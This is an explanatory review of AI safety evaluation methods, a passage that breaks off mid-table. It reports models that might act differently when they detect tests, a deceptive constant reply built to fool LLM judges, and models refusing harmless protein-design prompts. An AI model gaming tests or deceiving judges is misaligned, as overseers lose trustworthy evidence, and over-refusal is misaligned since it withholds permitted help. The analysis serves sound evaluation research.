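Most benchmarks sample one or a few answers per question, but a model may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the StrongREJECT requests to five open models, 10,000 times each, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
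|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on one try and are ten points apart after 10,000. (The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the single try always took the most likely next word and the others sampled at random.)

Another model judged the 10,000 answers to each request, so even rare mistakes could add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having a harmful answer. But only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B were marked this way, so the judge's error rate on that model is at most about one in 50,000, if its mistakes fall evenly across requests. Unless the judge is much worse at judging Llama's answers, its mistakes can't explain most of the 74%.

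An average failure rate doesn't show how failures are distributed over requests. One model might always fail on 1% of requests and never on the rest, while another fails 1% of the time on every request. Both have a failure rate of 1%. But if someone picks a random request and tries it 100 times, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1% with the first model and 63% with the second.

For ordinary use, the average may be what matters. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts 100 times each on four models and multiplied each failure rate by the expected number of uses. The comparison between models depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If only harmful answers count, Gemma 3N E4B has 5,361 expected failures per 100,000 uses and GPT-OSS-20B has 1,262, a ratio of 4.2. Counting other failures to refuse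 as well raises the ratio to 11.4, and adding gibberish lowers it to 2.5. Broadwater also found that fewer prompts had no failures after 100 tries than after three, but this is weak evidence of anything, since extra tries can only add failures.

### Which metrics a sample can rank

Evaluability, as Aiyer and colleagues define it, requires a finite sample to be enough for ranking any two models, either up to a small tolerance ε (the strong version) or up to a constant factor c as well (the weak one). The tester knows both models completely, including the probability that each assigns to every document, but knows the real source of documents only through a sample. A metric f measures how far a model is from that source, so lower is better. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model has to satisfy

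f(chosen model) ≤ c × f(other model) + ε

The sample size may depend on ε, δ and c, but not on the models or the source. Strong evaluability is the case c = 1.

The positive results concern metrics built from yes-or-no tests of a document, such as whether it has at least 500 words. The metric is the largest gap, on any test in a collection, between the share of real documents that pass and the share of the model's documents that pass. Whether a sample can rank models by this metric depends on the collection's VC dimension, which is the largest number of documents that its tests can sort into passes and fails in every possible way. The collection of all minimum-length tests has a VC dimension of 1, because any one document can pass or fail depending on the test, but no test passes the shorter of two documents while failing the longer.

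If the VC dimension d is finite, the metric is strongly evaluable from a sample of order

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

If it is infinite, the metric is weakly evaluable with c = 3, and no smaller factor is possible. The collection of all conceivable tests is of this kind. Its metric is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the source and the model give to any event. When the better model is at a distance of 0.1, the best possible guarantee still allows the tester to pick a model at a distance of about 0.3.

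A large enough finite test is guaranteed to give a good estimate of refusal rates and attack success rates, which use a single yes-or-no test, but this guarantee disappears if a score has no upper limit. If a tester gave every output an uncapped damage figure in dollars, the resulting metric would not be even weakly evaluable, because an output too rare to appear in the sample could dominate the average.

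The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is not evaluable. It is the average, over real documents, of the log of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability, and it equals cross-entropy minus a constant that is the same for every model. The Rényi divergences, a related family with KL as a limiting case, are not evaluable either. The proof for both needs only three documents.

| Document | Probability under model 1 | Probability under model 2 |
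|---|---|---|
| Common | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| Rare A | η × e^(−M) | η |
| Rare B | η | η × e^(−M) |

Suppose the real source matches one of the models, but the tester doesn't know which. The right model has a KL divergence of zero and the wrong one has about ηM. If η is one in a million and M is ten million, the wrong model's divergence is about 10. Yet a sample of 1,000 documents has a 99.9% chance of containing only the common document, and in that case the tester can't tell which model is right. The weaker standard doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is still zero. For a larger sample, the same argument works with a smaller η and a larger M.

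This is an extreme worst case. If a language model never gives any word a probability below some fixed floor, it can't give a document of limited length an arbitrarily small probability. Its cross-entropy is then an average of bounded numbers, so a large enough sample can estimate it.

Perplexity, the usual score for language models on held-out text, is the exponential of the measured cross-entropy, so it has the same problem as KL. Even with unlimited data, it can also rank one model above another that is closer to the real distribution in total variation distance. For example, suppose real text consists of one common document (99%) and one rare one (1%).

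| | Common document | Rare document | Text nobody writes | Total variation distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | nearly 100% | e^(−100) | 0% | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| Model B | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.49 | 2.1 |

Lower perplexity is better, so model B scores better than model A, even though B produces junk about half the time. Model A scores worse because of a single blind spot, despite everything else it gets right.

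Perplexity ranks models correctly by total variation distance, up to the tolerance ε, if at least one of them gives every document its true probability to within a relative error of order ε². Cutting off extreme ratios does not always fix the problem. For example, the coverage profile, which is the share of real text to which a model gives at most 1/N of the true probability, fails even the weak standard because a tiny change can push a document across the threshold. It becomes strongly evaluable if no document lies near the threshold and every real document has at least some minimum probability.

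### Tests that a model can recognise

The zero-failure bound applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks what follows if a model can pick up cues that it is being tested, such as a standard opening instruction or a familiar style of question.

Here, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each response, given the conversation so far and any such cue. The theorem assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of possible conversations, that policies can depend on cues, and that two policies exist that respond identically to everything the test can contain, including cues, but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of behaviour can tell those two policies apart.

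The proof writes out the probability of a transcript during the test:

P(transcript) = Σ P(z | test) × Π P(message i | conversation so far) × P(response i | conversation so far, message i, z)

The sum runs over cues z and the product over turns i. The test determines the cues and the tester determines the messages, so those factors are the same for both policies. The response probabilities are also the same, by assumption. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under both policies, and so does every collection of transcripts. Any statistic computed from the transcripts has the same distribution for both policies, and a longer test only adds transcripts drawn in the same way under both.

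A simulation shows how much two agents with similar test results can differ in deployment. Each agent has to cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. Guardrails always mark the bridge in tests, but only half the time in deployment. The first agent always avoids the lava, while the second takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

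Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one of two harmless labels depending on whether its instructions described a test or a deployment. With the familiar wording, it chose the right label on every new prompt. With paraphrased instructions, it did so only 15.9% of the time, which Santos-Grueiro interprets as uncertainty about which policy the model will follow. But two-thirds of the answers to paraphrased instructions contained neither label, and all but one of the rest gave the "test" label, whichever setting the instructions described. Paraphrasing seems mostly to have stopped the model from answering in the required format. The experiment shows that a small network can hold a policy of this kind, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one, because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to have it.

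### What the theorem adds

The theorem's assumptions already contain much of its conclusion. If two policies agree on every test and differ elsewhere, the tests can't separate them. The same would be true of any two systems, and the proof doesn't need cues. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility, which seems right.

The cues explain why random sampling doesn't help the tester. A drug trial on randomly chosen patients is informative about everyone else because anyone could have been in it, and the rule of three relies on the same reasoning. But if a model can detect tests, every real use has a feature that no test prompt has, so the sample contains nothing from the population of interest. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) likewise argues that behaviour alone cannot rule out policies that act differently under test, as long as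 tests reveal that they are tests. The worry is plausible, since Santos-Grueiro cites earlier studies in which models adapted to being assessed.

The paper also bounds how far behaviour can shift. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, when tests and real uses are equally common. Then for any behaviour,

|probability in tests − probability in real use| ≤ √(2I)

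If the observations carry 0.001 nats of information about the setting, the two probabilities differ by at most 4.5 percentage points, so making tests more realistic helps. But the bound is nearly useless for rare failures, because guaranteeing a difference below one in 10,000 would require the observations to carry less than five billionths of a nat. This information is also hard to measure. Testers could train a classifier to spot tests, but the model might detect cues that the classifier misses.

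The theorem limits only what a tester can conclude from good behaviour. A harmful answer during a test still counts against a model, however it behaves elsewhere.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

When failures are rare but not hidden, testers can do better than counting them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that a query elicits some unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse two queries in testing, even though one had a one-in-a-thousand chance of eliciting something worse and the other had a one-in-a-trillion chance. These probabilities are informative even when testers observe no failures.

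Jones and colleagues then examine how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. On the scale −log(−log p), it often rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^(−8) and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^(−6). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 10^(−4.5) for 10,000 queries and about 10^(−3.4) for 100,000.

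They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several of Anthropic's models. Forecasts from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability among 90,000 queries in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

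Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but excludes other ways of conveying the same information. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same distribution.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives two conditions for an accurate forecast. The line has to stay straight all the way to deployment scale, because the forecast will be too low if the risk starts to climb faster. The test queries also have to include the riskiest kinds. If one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the ordinary queries. No forecaster can correct for this if the scores on common queries carry little information about the rare ones.

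Real prompts can break these conditions. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and scored the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, by factors of 5 to 246. However, each forecast used only 44 prompts, and each factor comes from the deployment size where that model's forecast was worst, so these figures don't show how wrong the method usually is. They propose fine-tuning the model until its worst cases are easier to predict. On the toxic prompts, a version of this fine-tuning that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They caution that training a model against a risk score can make that score a worse measure of risk.

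Forecasts also need good estimates of very small probabilities, and getting these by ordinary sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely it was under the original model relative to the copy. An answer that is 1,000 times likelier under the copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. They also found that the risk can differ greatly between wordings of the same request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 innocent paraphrases it was 19%.

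*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability of still rarer events, between 10^(−5) and 10^(−9), by breaking each event into a chain of more common ones, just as a one-in-a-billion chance is nine successive one-in-ten chances. The method uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Older methods that search for inputs that trigger the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero, the same misleading estimate that a test with no failures gives. Which of the remaining methods was best depended on whether underestimates were considered worse than overestimates. All the models were tiny, with at most four layers.

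None of these techniques helps with a model that recognises tests. The two policies in Santos-Grueiro's theorem have identical response probabilities throughout the test, so the techniques would give them identical forecasts.

### Evidence from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro argues that testers could separate such policies by recording the model's activations along with its responses. The theorem no longer applies if the two policies produce different distributions of activations in some of the tested conversations. Such a difference is plausible for a model that detects cues, since the detection has to run during the test too.

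Networks differ internally for many harmless reasons, so finding a difference would not be enough. The tester would also need to know which activations accompany behaviour that changes outside the test. One way to learn this is to study models trained to behave differently in tests, but researchers would then have to show that a policy that arose by accident would look similar internally. Santos-Grueiro calls the link between internal features and robust alignment an open problem, and does not claim that current tools can provide guarantees.

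A test that also records activations is still finite. If a mechanism is inactive on every tested input, the activations will not reveal it, even though it is present in the weights. A tester would have to identify it from the weights or find an input that activates it.

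## Models built to do nothing that still score well

The proofs about calibration and finite tests mostly concern hypothetical models. But a null model, which ignores its input, takes only a few lines of code to build, and running it on a benchmark shows what score a model can get by doing nothing.

If a null model scores well, a model can score well without being good, but most of the high scorers may still be good. Suppose a leaderboard lists 200 models, of which 20 are good. All 20 score above 80%, and no mediocre model does. If one null model on the list also scores above 80%, 20 of the 21 high scorers are good. If 20 null models do, only half of the high scorers are good. A buyer who has only the scores can't tell which case applies. Someone who has also used a model for five minutes can usually rule out that it is a null model, so a high score may still be good evidence for them.

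A passive null model returns nothing, or a fixed output chosen without regard to the scoring, such as a refusal of every request. If it scores well, ordinary models can get the same credit by accident. Other null models return a reply that someone wrote to deceive the judge. These reveal a weakness in the judge, but an honest developer's model is much less likely to exploit it by accident.

### One reply to every question

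The best-known null model comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, October 2024), which tested three popular benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto compare each answer with one from a reference model, and MT-Bench scores each answer from 1 to 10. On each benchmark, the null model gave the same reply to every question. The reply answered none of them and was written only to mislead the judge.

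| Benchmark | Questions | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (mark out of 10) | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model's lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is within the margin of error, but a null model should not even tie with the best model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an existing safeguard raised the null model's score. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, but the benchmark adjusts for length to offset the judge's preference for longer answers. Because the deceptive reply was short, the adjustment added almost ten percentage points.

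Zheng and colleagues prepared the reply without using the benchmarks' questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this. They also tried constant replies that were merely persuasive. On AlpacaEval 2.0, these won less than 1% of comparisons. The judge was therefore quite good at rejecting irrelevant answers when nothing in them confused it, and AlpacaEval 2.0 passes the passive version of the test easily. (Length and style can still distort the win rates of honest entries, but that is a different problem from rewarding a reply that ignores the question.)

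The 86.5% score is a reason to distrust scores from anyone with a motive to cheat, such as the valuable publicity of a high place on a leaderboard. It is only weak evidence that the other models on the 2024 leaderboard were bad. The weakness could also matter for honest developers, because training a model to maximise a judge's score could in principle lead it to a deceptive reply that nobody intended. All three scores in the table came from one judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4, so they don't show how easily such a reply would fool a newer judge.

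### Agents that do nothing

A model that does nothing can score well when doing nothing is sometimes correct. τ-bench tests AI agents as customer-service staff for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change records in a database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

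An agent that does nothing can score well on τ-bench because the benchmark scores outcomes. A program compares the final database with the correct one. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules say can't be changed, so the correct final database is the one the agent started with. An agent that does nothing leaves the same database as one that checks the rules and declines the request.

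The GPT-4o agent's overall score of 35% is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles the other 62% of airline tasks, which require it to do something. It could have succeeded only on impossible tasks, or it could have failed all of those and completed 56% of the others (35 / 62). Separate success rates for the two kinds of task would remove this ambiguity, just as separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts distinguish the careful model from the inverted one. The do-nothing agent would get 100% on the impossible tasks and 0% on the rest.

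Scoring outcomes is otherwise a sensible design. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, replayed a successful τ-bench conversation through the official scoring program, and it passed. When they corrupted one change to the database, or gave the customer a wrong answer, it failed. In September 2026 they recounted the shop tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing and found 5 out of 115, or 4.3%. Zhu and colleagues' figure of 6% would be about seven tasks. The difference may arise because the recount includes only tasks that require neither a change to the database nor any particular information in the reply. On either count, the free credit is a minor problem for the shop tasks but a serious one for the airline tasks, which use the same scoring rule.

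WebArena tests agents on websites, and some of its questions have no answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the language model that judges replies to these questions accepts an empty reply as correct. This and a flaw in the benchmark's text matching inflate scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, which is a small error unless the agents being compared have similar scores.

Agents built to do real work can also score well after producing nothing. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a run on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long practical tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to summarise a book chapter. It opened the file and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring program gave it full marks. Shao and colleagues classify this as a scoring fault rather than an exploit, because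 the agent did nothing to obtain the marks. When they rescored the submission with the validity check enforced, it got zero.

This single case, published in July 2026, can't show how often such errors happen. Shao and colleagues found some kind of misleading score in 6 of the 105 WildClawBench runs they examined, but they had picked all 105 because they looked suspicious. The case does show that passive null models are relevant to ordinary results. An agent that crashes or gives up early produces the same output as a passive null model, so a benchmark that rewards the null model will also reward the failed agent.

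### When a script ties with the best models

Zhang and colleagues built ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to download trade records from a simulated service that sometimes fails and sometimes returns duplicate records, remove the duplicates and submit the rest. On the published leaderboard, Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script containing no language model scored 96.8.

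One reason for the high scores was the scaffold, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools. It retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which left the model almost nothing to do. The other reason was the scoring program, which graded the format of the submission and the agent's own report of its work without checking the records. On one task, an empty submission with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1. A submission of 2,345 invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records.

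The script's score shows that a language model adds almost nothing to the result, and the empty submission's score shows that most of the marks don't depend on the records. Zhang and colleagues then tested the effect of repairing each of these faults. They ran seven models on one task, five times each, with and without the helpful scaffold, and graded every submission both by the original method and by its F1 score against the true records.

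| | Original scoring | Comparison with true records |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold does the work | All seven models: 0.987 | All seven models: 1.000 |
| Model does the work | 0 to 0.948 | 0 to 1.000 |

Fixing only the scoring leaves all seven models with identical scores, because the scaffold produces correct records whichever model is attached to it. A tester who had found only that fault could have concluded that the models were equally good. Removing only the scaffold reveals differences, but the original scoring distorts them. It gave Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 for submissions with no correct records and GPT-5 only 0.768 for perfect ones. With both fixes, four models score 1.000, GPT-4o scores 0.4 and the other two score zero.

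ComtradeBench seems unusual in grading form alone. Zhang and colleagues classified the scoring of nine agent benchmarks, in several cases just by reading the code, and only theirs did this. They also ran 400 tests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether models write correct instructions for software tools. Instructions with the details left blank failed every time, as did invented ones, so null models can also show that a benchmark lacks a particular flaw.

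### Interpretability scores for untrained networks

Santos-Grueiro argues that recording a model's activations may help testers detect policies that behave well only when tested. But the tools for interpreting activations are also evaluated with summary statistics, and researchers have tested those statistics on null models too.

One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a few ingredients at a time. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, the standard version computes

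h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first step, the encoder, decides which ingredients are present. These are the entries of h, called latents, and there are usually many times more of them than there are activations. The second step, the decoder, adds up a fixed pattern of activations for each latent that is present, to give the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

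‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hⱼ|

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions and the second penalizes using many latents at once. Researchers hope each latent will then correspond to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or DNA sequences.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. The model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description, such as "words about deadlines". A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the automatic interpretability score.

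Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a high score shows that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They used Pythia models, a family of open transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models), with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the parameters with random numbers to make versions that had learned nothing, then trained autoencoders on the real and random versions and scored 100 latents from each.

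For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers found different scores for trained and random models. The score also fell almost to the level of guessing in a control where Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that a repeated word got different noise each time.

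The control suggests that autoencoders score well on random networks because these networks still turn the same word into similar activations each time, which lets an autoencoder find latents that respond to particular words. "Active on the word *Tuesday*" accurately describes such a latent and deserves a high score for accuracy, even though the latent has nothing to do with training. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but stayed low in random models. The autoencoders therefore found different things in the two kinds of network, but the interpretability score didn't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing useful from trained models.

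Scores based on concepts that people have labelled may be more sensitive. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 autoencoders on eight metrics, several of which use such concepts. One measures whether a classifier that confuses people's professions with their gender gets better at identifying professions after a few gender-related latents are deleted. On this metric and one other, the best design beat the rest by 30 to 40%, whereas automatic interpretability often barely separates the designs. But a metric that separates two autoencoder designs might still fail to separate a learned feature from a random one.

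In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. They fixed the encoder at random values in one baseline and the decoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's patterns could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. They reported that baselines of this kind scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting labelled concepts with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts inside the model (0.73 against 0.72). An edit succeeds if, for instance, it makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

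These results are less damning than they look, because the soft-frozen baseline allows too much learning to be a good null model. Each pattern must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A pattern that starts out unrelated to some real feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The stricter baselines did noticeably worse on editing, scoring about 0.6. They also explained only 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen baseline and 85% for full training. Editing scores and explained variance therefore do respond to learning, at least when the baseline is random enough.

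Concept detection is the weakest of the metrics. An autoencoder with a random decoder scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as a fully trained one. One with a random encoder scored 0.65, which is also what Karvonen and colleagues got from the raw activations of the same layer of the same model, Gemma-2-2B, without an autoencoder. Baselines like these are needed to find the bottom of the useful range, which seems to run from about 0.65 to 0.72. A difference of 0.03 looks trivial but is nearly half that range.

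Korznikov and colleagues' most convincing evidence comes from artificial data, where they knew the true features. They mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, making some features much more common than others, and trained four designs of autoencoder to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. One design recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The percentages may not carry over to real models, where features don't occur independently of one another as these did. But unlike the random baselines, this test compares how many true features autoencoders recover when they explain about the same share of the variance.

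## Refusal rates on matched harmful and harmless prompts

A program that refuses everything gets a perfect score on any test made up only of harmful prompts. It fails once harmless prompts are added, but a crude model can still pass if the two kinds of prompt look different. For example, if the harmful prompts were about toxins and the harmless ones about cakes, a model could separate them by checking for the word "toxin", and it might then refuse toxicologists' harmless questions. A matched design guards against this by including versions of each task that differ only in risk. If a model answers one version and refuses another, the difference in risk is the most likely reason.

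### RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues ran RefusalBench in May 2026. Its 141 prompts about protein design form 47 sets of three, each with a harmless, a borderline and a "dual-use" version (research that could serve good or harmful ends). In one set, every prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the harmless version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin under US government controls in the dual-use version. Public databases and official lists determine the risk level, so nobody had to judge each prompt.

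Nineteen models answered each prompt five times, which gave 13,389 usable responses. Three other models judged nearly all of the responses by majority vote, but only two judged those from a model added late. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the nineteen models.

| Model | All prompts | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
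| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0.379 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

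J here is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on harmless prompts, and it ignores the borderline prompts. Grok has the highest J but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Its first place is not secure. If the five tries at a prompt usually come out the same way, each risk level has only 47 independent results, and Grok's lead of 0.11 over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is little more than one standard error. Its lead over Kimi is far too large to be due to chance.

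The refusal rate could mislead a developer comparing versions of Claude Opus. It rose from 75.0% for Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7, mostly because the newer model refused more harmless prompts. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so none of the new refusals could come from that group. Going by the majority of five tries per prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 answered, and 21 of them were harmless. It answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. The test included no attacks, so it didn't measure whether Opus 4.7 is harder to trick. Nearly all the Claude refusals cited a safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of standard refusal templates. The figures therefore describe the service a customer gets, including any filters around the model.

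Weidener and colleagues conclude that ranking models by refusal rate gives systematically wrong safety rankings. Their figures support this only for the models that refuse often. Among the seven with the highest refusal rates, the rank correlation between refusal rate and J is about −0.77, so the order is nearly reversed. Across all 19 models, it is about +0.78. Eleven models refused fewer than 10% of all prompts, and a model that hardly ever refuses can't discriminate much between harmful and harmless prompts, so these models are mostly at the bottom of both rankings. In this test, refusal rate separated models with safeguards from models without them fairly well, but it ranked the models with safeguards badly.

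### What a yes-or-no label hides

The judges chose among five labels: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (answering a different or narrower question), direct refusal, and no usable response. Partial compliance means the model addressed the task but left out something substantial and added caveats, yet a refusal rate counts it as an answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 refused similar shares of dual-use prompts (17.0% and 14.0%), but MiniMax complied fully far more often. It complied fully with 64.7% of the prompts and partially with 19.1%, while Gemini complied fully with 16.2% and partially with 64.3%. Nine of the 18 frontier models (the panel without Llama) refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and complied partially with at least a tenth of them.

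Nobody has established how much these partial answers would help someone with bad intentions. Weidener and colleagues say they could range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a pointer towards harmless information. Across the nine models, about a third of the partial answers (175 of 540) mentioned a safety concern. Until someone grades their content, we can't tell whether Gemini is much safer than its refusal rate suggests or only slightly safer.

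The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. The paper's methods section defines refusals as direct refusals and unusable responses, but its tables report direct and indirect refusals. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the choice of definition changes the dual-use refusal rate from 31.0% to 42.1%.

The paper's evidence doesn't support its inference that the judges disagreed only about the type of refusal. Each of the three judges gave a different label to 257 responses, and 256 of these ended up with a label from the refusing or unusable categories. But ties went to the strictest label, and any three different labels out of the five include at least one from those categories. The result would therefore have looked much the same if the judges had disagreed completely about whether the model refused. This affects only 2% of responses, so it hardly changes the refusal rates.

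### Should a model refuse the dual-use prompts?

J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is disputable. A protein that binds tightly to a toxin could be the start of an antidote, and the prompts present the work as legitimate research. Someone who thinks a model should help with it would count Grok's 81.7% as over-refusal. J measures how closely a model's refusals follow official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. Weidener and colleagues also work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that builds research tools on models like these, so they have a commercial interest in fewer refusals. That doesn't affect the counts, but it is a reason to examine how they chose which responses to measure.

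They partly address the problem with 15 further prompts that explicitly aim at harm and have no defensive or medical purpose. Using these as the positives doesn't change the findings for the main cases. Grok still comes first with a J of 0.970, Opus 4.7 stays at 0.234 and Kimi gets 0.085. Other models' scores change a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 0.132 to 0.922, because it refuses blatantly dangerous prompts but rarely the subtler ones, and GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.379 to 0.064. The rank correlation between the overall refusal rate and J drops to about 0.36.

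*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, gives more mixed results. It covered 52 models, using 398 biology prompts that experts thought a model should refuse for general users and 144 that they thought it should answer. Three of the models appear in both studies, with the following results.

| Model | Weidener and colleagues: dual-use / harmless refused | J | Marshall and colleagues: hazardous / harmless refused | J |
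|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% / 3.0% | 0.79 | 80.2% / 2–5% | about 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% / 76.6% | 0.23 | 95.5% / 21.3% | 0.74 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% / 91.5% | 0.04 | under 30% / about 2% or less | under 0.30 |

Grok does well in both studies. Opus 4.7 nearly matches it in the second, so its poor J in the first may be specific to protein design. Kimi discriminates poorly in both, but for opposite reasons, since it refused almost everything in one and answered most of the hazardous prompts in the other. The studies used different prompts and settings, and neither study explains the discrepancy. Kimi's 94.6% therefore does not describe the model in general.

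The second study doesn't use matched prompts. Its harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, so style may have helped some models tell them apart.

Instructions from the company deploying a model can also change its refusal rate. Weidener and colleagues tested four versions of such instructions on 36 of their prompts. Amazon Nova Pro never refused under three of them, but refused 86.7% of the time when told to refuse if in doubt. Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% of the time under all four.

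### Restoring the harmless prompts

Researchers often test whether a model's safeguards still work when someone encodes a harmful request, but they usually report only how the model handles harmful requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) reports how four small open models handled both 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, in plain text and in an encoding the models could usually read.

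| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless refused | J | Encoded: harmful / harmless refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
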